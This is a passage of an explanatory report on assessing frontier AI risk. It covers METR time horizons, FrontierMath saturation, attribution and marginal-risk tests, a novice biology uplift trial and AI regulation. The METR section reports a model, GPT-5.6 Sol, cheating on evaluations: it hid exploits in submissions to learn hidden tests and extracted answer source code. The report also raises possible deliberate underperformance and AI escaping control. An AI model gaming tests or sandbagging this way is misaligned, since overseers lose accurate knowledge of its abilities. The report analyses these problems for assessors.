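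Some of the shortfall is due to chance. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter post on results from 2025 reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, or 13%, but together solved eight. One run used the ChatGPT web app and the other used Epoch's own harness, so chance may not explain the whole difference, but either run alone would have missed two problems the model could solve.

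Repeated failures give stronger evidence that a model can't do a task, but they can't rule out a low success rate. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 3 per cent success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so 100 straight failures are still just compatible with that rate. An attacker who made 100 attempts at the same rate would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

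This calculation covers only the prompts and tools that the testers used. A better harness can raise scores greatly, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and a model's refusal of a dangerous request doesn't show whether it could have fulfilled it. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR a "railfree" version of the model, the model's raw written reasoning, and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. Each of these makes it more likely that a failure in testing reflects a lack of ability.

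The model might also underperform deliberately. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Assessors therefore can't assume that a model is performing as well as it can, although METR's observation doesn't show that Sol held back on purpose.

An argument from inability holds that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, and it rests on four premises. The harm must require the tested task, so that a system that fails the test cannot cause the harm. The testers must have tried at least as hard as a capable attacker would, with the same tools. There must be reason to think the system performed as well as it could. Its performance must also fall far enough short of dangerous that later improvements in how people use it would not close the gap. If the premises are independent and an assessor is 90 per cent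 confident in each, the assessor can be only about 66 per cent confident that all four hold.

The premises are easy to defend for weak systems. A model that cannot write a correct ten-line program will not produce new malware, however it is prompted, and an afternoon of testing is enough to establish that. Each premise becomes harder to defend as models improve. Once a model passes the test, the assessor can no longer argue that it lacks the capability, and needs different evidence to show that safeguards will prevent the harm.

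### How tests run out

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR gives a model many software tasks, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains that it then fits a logistic curve to the success rates. Such a curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

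The fit needs tasks on both sides of *h*. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR brackets a model's ability between easy tasks it can do and hard ones it can't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also had to decide what counted as success. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness, and got three very different horizons depending on how it scored the cheating.

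| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The result depends on how many cheats the testers detect and how they score them, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also change how often a model cheats. Discarding the attempts with cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. If horizons double every four months, the lowest and highest estimates are about a year and a half of progress apart.

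The standard method also discards useful information. An agent that extracts a hidden answer fails the assigned task but shows that it can do something the testers did not want. An assessor worried about agents that get around restrictions may learn more from the cheating than from the score.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend together suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on the developer's own figures and partly on the assumption that progress has not suddenly jumped, which is one of the things an assessment is supposed to check.

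FrontierMath Tier 4 has little room left to measure progress because a model has solved almost all of it. When Epoch AI released the set in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or 6.25% according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on the prediction-market site Manifold. The higher figure equals three of the 48 private problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%.

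The two scores come from different problem sets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a follow-up update in June addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 private and two public problems. Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems.

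Flawed problems cannot explain the rise, however. Even if the best model of July 2025 was marked wrong on all 12 corrected problems only because of Epoch's errors, its corrected score would be 15 of 41, or 37%. OpenAI's access to part of the benchmark, which it funded, cannot explain the rise either. Epoch had withheld 20 of the original 48 problems from OpenAI, and at least 13 of those remained after seven problems were removed. Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least 12 that OpenAI had not been given, assuming Epoch continued to withhold them.

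The rise is therefore real, but the test can measure little further improvement, because even a model twice as good as Astra could solve at most one more problem.

### Newer tests and their limits

METR had already changed its approach by September 2026, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 using just five tasks over ten business days (METR, 2026). The tasks included a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments and a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

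The speedrun is also the basis of a newer METR measure, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and a human get the same improvement for the same money. People spend roughly $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Six models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure has no maximum score, but it cannot show which of two models is more capable if neither makes real progress, as happened with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Assessors therefore need several tests with overlapping ranges to cover both weak and strong models.

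*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a larger update that METR published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length now doubles every 3.6 months. If Astra, a later and stronger model than Sol, manages about 40 hours, 270 hours was probably a large overestimate of what Sol could do honestly.

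The models did less well on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The analysis of competence and incompetence is meant to catch this unevenness. A hospital that saw only the results of the week-long tasks might trust a purchasing agent with decisions that depend on judgement, like the one about the antidote.

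Other new benchmarks again start with low scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models in eleven fields, from chip design to law, and reports a best score of 12%. That leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 also started low, so the result offers little reassurance about the coming year.

### How long a result stays valid

A test shows what a system can do only on the date it is tested, so assessors leave a safety margin between the ability they measured and the ability they think would be dangerous. METR reasoned this way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model. It had already judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and runs outside its developer's control. It then found that the new model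 was a small enough step for that judgement to cover it. The model's time horizon was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and nothing critical to risk had changed in its affordances, architecture or training incentives.

If the horizon doubles every *T* months, a margin of *M* times the measured value lasts *T* × log₂*M* months. Suppose, purely for illustration, that danger began at 40-hour tasks. With a doubling time of four months, the margin for Codex-Max would last almost 16 months measured from its central estimate, but only 11 measured from the top of its range. For Sol, the top of the range on METR's standard method is already 40 hours, so no margin would remain.

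The same arithmetic shows how quickly an assessment becomes outdated. If task length doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*T*) over *m* months. With a four-month doubling time, task length would grow eightfold between yearly assessments, or by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly ones. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the yearly growth would be about tenfold.

Reassessing only on a fixed schedule is inadequate because progress can come in jumps. METR's conditions for Codex-Max suggest that a new kind of access, a different architecture, or training that rewards different behaviour would be better triggers. It would also make sense to reassess when a routine test result departs from the trend, when a model reaches the top of a test that the old conclusion relied on, or when its rate of cheating rises. Some developers write capability thresholds into their safety policies,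 but these are useful as triggers only if the tests can still detect when a model crosses them.

The effect of a longer task horizon on risk depends on how long the hardest step towards a given harm takes, so an eightfold increase in the horizon does not imply an eightfold increase in risk. On the logistic curve with β set to 1, raising the horizon from 5 hours to 40 barely changes the chance of completing a five-minute task, which goes from 98 to nearly 100 per cent. For a 40-hour task, the chance rises from 11 to 50 per cent, and for a 400-hour task from about 1 to 9 per cent. With a steeper curve, the chance of completing the 400-hour task could grow far more than eightfold.

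Many harms also depend on things that a longer horizon does not change. A model that can plan a week's laboratory work still needs someone with a laboratory, and the purchasing agent still needs suppliers that will sell to it. Witkin points out that METR's original tasks had automatic scoring, involved no other agents and rarely punished mistakes, so they are quite unlike the hospital's purchasing. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of the real research tasks its models complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If he is right, a yearly assessment of work inside a company may go out of date more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. The benchmarks may still be a better guide to attacks such as breaking into a server, where the attacker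 can see at once whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't.

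## When does a threat count as attributable to advanced AI?

Assessors need to know more than what a system can do to decide which harms to attribute to it. People committed fraud, wrote malware and spread false news long before language models existed. If assessors count every harm in which AI played some part, they will include crimes that would have happened anyway, but if they count only harms that were impossible before AI, they will leave out most of what it makes worse.

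### Four tests, on a fraud and on trust in the news

In one invented case, a gang clones the voice of a company's finance director from a recorded speech, phones an accounts clerk and persuades him to send £200,000 abroad. The clerk skips the usual call back to the director. In a second invented case, the share of a country's people who trust the news falls from 50 to 40 per cent in five years, while machine-written articles, some of them false, spread across the web.

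A harm passes the necessity test if it would not have happened without AI. If the gang could have fooled the same clerk with a forged email, the theft fails the test, even though the gang used a cloned voice. The test can't be applied to the fall in trust, because nobody can rerun the five years without AI. Meta applies a strict version to single models. Its framework, as quoted in the Centre for the Governance of AI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), places a model at the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this wording excludes any model with an equally capable rival.

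A threat passes the difference test if AI made the harm more likely or more severe. Suppose the gang tries 100 firms, and the cloned voice fools six of them where forged emails would have fooled two. If those two are among the six, AI accounts for four of the six thefts, although nobody can tell which four. To apply the test to trust in the news, an assessor would need a comparison, such as one between regions that the machine-written articles reached at different times.

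Under the contribution test, a threat counts as attributable to AI if AI was one of its causes. Both cases pass easily, but so would a theft in which the gang used a chatbot only to correct its spelling. The telephone network also contributed, as did the clerk's missed call, which is a vulnerability in Zanotti and colleagues' terms.

A harm passes the foreseeability test if someone who knew the system's properties could have predicted it. Impersonation is an obvious misuse of a tool that copies a voice from a short recording. It is also easy to predict that people will use cheap text generation to produce false articles, but harder to predict that readers will stop believing true ones.

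| Test | What it tends to exclude | What it tends to include | Voice fraud | Falling trust in news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Harms with a substitute cause | Only harms that AI alone made possible | Fails if an email would have worked | Cannot be decided |
| Difference | Harms with no usable comparison | Old harms that AI increases | Passes for the group of thefts | Undecided without a comparison |
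| Contribution | Very little | Trivial contributions | Passes | Passes |
| Foreseeability | Surprises | Predictable harms that AI may not increase | Passes | Passes in part |

Assessors need different tests at different stages. When they choose which threats to examine, omitting a threat is worse than including an unnecessary one, so they should accept any threat that passes the contribution or the foreseeability test. Wisakanto and colleagues' framework is similarly broad, covering both direct and indirect pathways to harm. The difference test is more useful when assessors estimate how much a system adds to the risk. The necessity test is mostly useful for assigning blame after harm occurs, and it can give absurd results when there are several causes.

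### Absolute and marginal risk

The difference test can be written as a subtraction. If all harms are measured on one scale, the expected harm in a given state of the world *W* over a stated period is

R(W) = Σᵢ Lᵢ(W) × Xᵢ(W),

where Lᵢ(W) is the likelihood of scenario *i* in that world and Xᵢ(W) its severity. Absolute risk is R(W₁), the total in the world with the new system. Marginal risk is the increase over a baseline world W₀ without it:

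ΔR = R(W₁) − R(W₀).

If telephone fraud would cost a country £100 million a year without a new voice model and £112 million with it, the absolute risk is £112 million and the marginal risk is £12 million. Marginal risk can be negative, for example if banks use the model to detect fake voices and this prevents more fraud than the model adds.

The marginal figure should be an amount, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. Heart attacks kill far more people, so a 5% rise in deaths from each would mean many more additional deaths from heart attacks.

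Marginal risk is popular partly because it is easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are too rare to give reliable absolute figures, while comparisons can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, because the correct answers needed to score either one may be expensive, delayed or unknowable. Comparison also has a precedent in European transport regulation, where the GAMAB principle (named for its French initials) requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones.

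Wisakanto and colleagues aim for absolute estimates instead, which are harder to make but easier to compare with a limit on total harm. An assessor can't tell from a marginal estimate whether the total is tolerable without also knowing the baseline risk.

### Four baselines, four answers

Marginal risk depends as much on the baseline as on the system. Suppose a novice with access to a new model has a 6 per cent chance of completing some dangerous task within a year. The table uses invented numbers to show how the marginal risk changes with the baseline.

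| Baseline | Chance at baseline | Increase from the new model | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, but books, websites, ordinary software and hired experts | 3% | 3 points | Becomes harder to reconstruct as AI spreads |
| Internet search only | 2% | 4 points | Ignores other help that people could get |
| The developer's previous model | 5% | 1 point | Treats earlier increases as normal |
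| The best freely downloadable model | 5.5% | 0.5 points | Depends on the least cautious developer |

All four increases are correct, so a developer that reports "a small marginal risk" without naming the baseline tells readers very little. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds that developers use different baselines, including human performance.

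Human-uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task, often compare using the model with using internet search. This comparison is useful for assessing the risk from someone working alone, but it may overstate the risk from someone who could hire an expert.

A rival's model is a less stable baseline if people can access it only through the rival's servers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a company can withdraw such a model quickly, but nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once people have downloaded them. A developer that publishes weights because a rival's closed model can already do the same thing may therefore make a temporary danger permanent.

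### The argument for marginal risk, and some replies

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for assessing marginal risk. It covers open models, whose weights anyone can download. An open language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so may a public website. Showing that the model can supply this information therefore does not show that releasing it adds to the danger.

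Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the risk of open models. The assessor describes the threat and the attacker, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They considered those six insufficient on their own to show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong.

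Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low in 2024. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, they found considerable marginal risk. Image editors could already produce such pictures, but people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the adapted models easily, sometimes on a phone.

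The 2024 judgement about software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is not an open model, so this does not show that open models are dangerous in the same way, but the 2024 assumptions now need checking before they are reused.

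Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or account for threats that nobody yet understands. Their critics add that a comparison made on release day can miss what happens afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the marginal approach but warns that users can weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. It cites DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and argues that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model can still be easily jailbroken (talked out of its safety rules).

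Some threats did not exist before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models first and then the marginal risk they add, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. An AI system can't escape its developer's control in a world without AI, so the baseline risk is zero and the marginal risk equals the absolute risk.

It also matters who has to provide the evidence, because a developer may treat a model's added risk as small if studies have not shown any. Kapoor and colleagues' finding does not support that inference, since they found that the research could not establish the marginal risk in most cases. They asked for more empirical work, and biologists have since run a large experiment of the kind they had in mind.

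### A randomised trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a green fluorescent protein. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

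The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and one more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal.

Most participants in both groups failed, so the main result was uninformative. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Given the rate they observed in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore gives little reason to rule out an effect of that size.

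They then pooled results across tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models raises success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) and 2.62 (well over a doubling), and an 85.5% probability that access helps at all.

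For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by this ratio gives about 8.7%, with a range from 4.6% to 15.5%. The marginal effect on a novice could be anywhere from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of about nine.

There were clearer signs that the models helped with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. More people in the model group reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

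Because participants were assigned to groups at random, any difference between the groups beyond chance can be attributed to model access. This applies the difference test to groups, but the necessity test can't be settled for an individual, because the trial can't show whether any of the four people who succeeded in the model group would have failed without help. Help also can't be attributed to one company's model, since participants could switch between models freely.

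The result applies to novices using mid-2025 models without the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) that a public product might have. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. They had four hours of training in using language models, and Hong and colleagues think more proficient novices might benefit more. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. It better supports the conclusion that high scores on written biology tests can overstate the practical help a novice receives.

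An internet-only control group is also becoming hard to maintain. The researchers had to block AI summaries in search engines as well as chatbots. In a future trial, ordinary internet search might include a good deal of AI help, so the measured uplift could shrink even if the absolute risk had risen.

### How a moving baseline hides growth

Suppose a developer compares each model with its predecessor and accepts any increase in risk of up to 10%. Starting from an index of 100, five releases that each add 10% produce risks of 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161. In general, after *n* releases that each add a fraction *g*, the risk is

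Rₙ = R₀(1 + g)ⁿ,

and 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. The developer has accepted a 61% increase without ever approving a step larger than 10%. With a fixed limit of 50% above the starting level, the fifth release would have been over the line.

Smaller steps do not help, because the developer could release ten models that each add 5%, and the total would rise by 63%. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a LessWrong forum post, raises this objection and adds that the problem grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

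Multiplying by ten is too simple for some threats. If ten companies release equally capable models, an attacker may gain almost nothing from the last nine. Williams and colleagues say this holds only if attackers know about the riskiest model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by combining it with another. The harm from bad health advice, by contrast, grows with the number of people who receive it. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

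These distinctions matter because some developers' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to competitors in at least six of the thirteen published policies they examined in October 2025. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because the added risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. OpenAI allowed a similar adjustment only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and if OpenAI announced it and remained more protective than the other developer.

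It is hard to check whether such an adjustment is justified. A company may know little about a rival's safeguards, and may overestimate the rival's model or its own precautions. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more people.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the biology trial, describes the opposite difficulty, that a fixed historical standard is consistent but could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. This is a real drawback, and a developer's own safeguards may do little good if attackers can easily use another model. But the argument concerns what one company should do, and does not show that the total risk is acceptable.

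The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before using marginal comparisons, and notes that stronger defences can keep the added risk low as models improve. An assessor should report two numbers. The increase in risk over what is available now helps to predict the effect of one release, and the increase since a fixed date shows how much risk earlier releases have already added.

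### Two rules about what falls in scope

Laws and company policies use attribution tests to decide which risks a developer has to consider. The EU's AI Act has such a test in its definition of "systemic risk". According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), the definition is based on high-impact capabilities, effects across the market and the spread of harm along the value chain (the businesses that build on a model and sell the results). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

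"Specific" could mean that weaker models could not produce the harm. This strict reading works like a necessity test for a whole class of models, and it would exclude voice fraud because criminals don't need a frontier model to clone a voice. "Specific" could also mean only that frontier abilities make the harm distinctly worse. On this looser reading, fraud could qualify when an advanced model researches thousands of victims and conducts each conversation itself.

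Hacker and colleagues object that many models, not only the most advanced, can produce large-scale manipulation, discrimination and false output. They also note that research on systemic risk in finance, meaning the risk of a breakdown that spreads through a whole system, focuses on how institutions interact. They think the EU's Digital Services Act, which lists broad types of harm that large platforms must consider, identifies systemic risk better.

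A defender of the AI Act could answer that a narrow rule makes sense for duties that fall on a few developers, who can examine their own models but not the whole economy, and that other laws can deal with ordinary harms. But a model that matches the most advanced today may fall well behind in two years. Its abilities would then no longer count as high-impact under the Act's definition, although criminals could do just as much with them.

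OpenAI's rule is part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which dangerous capabilities to track. Under the five criteria in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk should be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework, but OpenAI still used it to classify Astra on 1 September.

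"Net new" excludes harms that people could already cause to the same degree without the technology, which keeps developers from spending effort on dangers that their models barely affect. How much it excludes depends on how the assessor describes the harm and which baseline they use. Telephone fraud is old, but a fraud in which one person holds ten thousand convincing conversations at once could be new. An ability that was new compared with the tools of five years ago may not be new compared with a model that anyone can download today.

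The slow decline of trust in news may fail several of the five criteria because it is hard to measure, has causes that predate AI, and happens over years. It might still qualify as irremediable if lost trust never returned, but an assessor would need evidence for that. The criteria are reasonable for choosing which emergencies to prepare for, as long as nobody treats the resulting list as a complete account of what AI makes worse.

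### Several AI causes, and harms that no single use produces

The necessity test fails when any one of several causes could be removed without preventing the harm. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. Yet together the companies caused the disease, and some courts would hold each of them liable.

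In such cases, it is better to ask whether a contribution was a necessary part of some group of causes that was sufficient for the harm. Any two mines form such a group, and one alone would not be sufficient, so all five count as causes. The same reasoning applies to two language models that an attacker could use interchangeably. Neither was necessary, because either was sufficient when added to the attacker's other resources.

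Two models used together can also increase risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one model raises the chance of a successful attack by 2 percentage points and another raises it by 3, but using both raises it by 15. If assessors examine the weaker model first, they attribute 2 points to it and the remaining 13 to the stronger one. If they start with the stronger model, they attribute 3 points to it and 12 to the weaker one. Averaging the two orders gives 7 points to the weaker model and 8 to the stronger, but this is only a convention for sharing responsibility. Assessors need the combined figure of 15 points to decide whether the danger is acceptable, and testing the models separately would not reveal it.

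Other harms appear only when many people use the same system. Suppose ten employers each use a different hiring model, and each model wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, all ten employers will reject the same qualified applicant about once in ten billion cases. If they all use one model that makes the same mistakes every time, all ten will reject one qualified applicant in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would not reveal the difference.

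Hacker and colleagues call this a single-model systemic risk, using "systemic" broadly to mean a failure that spreads through connected institutions. They distinguish it from cases where different models fail together because they share training data or design, such as several trading systems selling at once. AI may also form feedback loops with a social media platform, or become part of an institution such as the police, where biased predictions can influence which areas officers patrol.

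Kapoor and colleagues suggest that open models may make uniform failure less likely, because organisations can adapt them in different ways. An open release could increase the risk of misuse but make it less likely that every employer rejects the same applicant. An assessor would have to estimate these two effects separately. Estimating the second would require knowing how many employers use the model and how much they change it.

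## Which models and threats do laws and developers require to be assessed?

A full risk assessment takes time and money, so lawmakers can't use one to decide which models need assessing. They rely on quicker tests, such as how much computation went into a model or how much its developer earns, and then list the threats to examine. This approach may leave some dangerous models and serious threats unassessed.

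### How a model comes into scope

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every provider must document its model, tell the companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

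Most models reach the upper level because the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer chip performs. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, by considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Hacker and colleagues note that only one of these criteria concerns computation. They also argue that high capability should not be enough by itself to place a model in the upper level, because a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk.

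California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets its compute threshold ten times higher. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such a model must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties.

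To count as a catastrophe under the California law, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

Revenue indicates reasonably well which companies can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A start-up with billions in investment and few sales could train a model as dangerous as a higher-earning rival's and still have fewer duties.

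### What training compute measures and misses

For a standard language model, engineers estimate the training computation, or compute, as

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. In an invented example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses the line.

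Compute is a convenient test because a developer knows roughly how much its model will need before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure without running dangerous experiments. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable.

But the compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, matching a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would take 10²⁵ operations two years later and 5 × 10²⁴ a year after that, which is below the presumption's threshold. Hacker and colleagues add that advances in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, have made the threshold less reliable. Training compute also doesn't reflect changes made after training, such as the change of harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

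The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models had assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would cross 10²⁵ within a few years. In a statement that appears with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

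Compute also does not measure exposure. Hacker and colleagues point out that a small model built deep into critical infrastructure may matter more than a huge one that few institutions use. They accept that lawmakers may still want a threshold, to spare small companies or to give everyone a clear line, but they object that the Act presents this practical choice as a statement about where systemic risk can arise.

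### ESM3, a protein model that may fall outside the law

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user enters what they know about a protein, such as part of its sequence, its shape or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The developer offers the 7-billion and 98-billion versions only through its servers, with safety filters.

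In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Even small improvements at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing them all. If the chance of success at each of four steps rose from 50 to 60 per cent (invented figures), the chance of completing all four would roughly double, from 6 to 13 per cent. But if one step, such as obtaining the materials, stayed almost impossible, the chance of completing the whole attack would stay near zero.

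They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. The evidence that ESM3 is dangerous is therefore weak, but Qureshi and colleagues make a stronger case that the law may not require anyone to assess whether it is.

Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk. Such a model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in other products. Other software can clearly build on ESM3, but whether the model is general enough is debatable. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, suggests that a model counts as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data without human labels. Another recital gives models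 that handle text, audio, images or video as examples.

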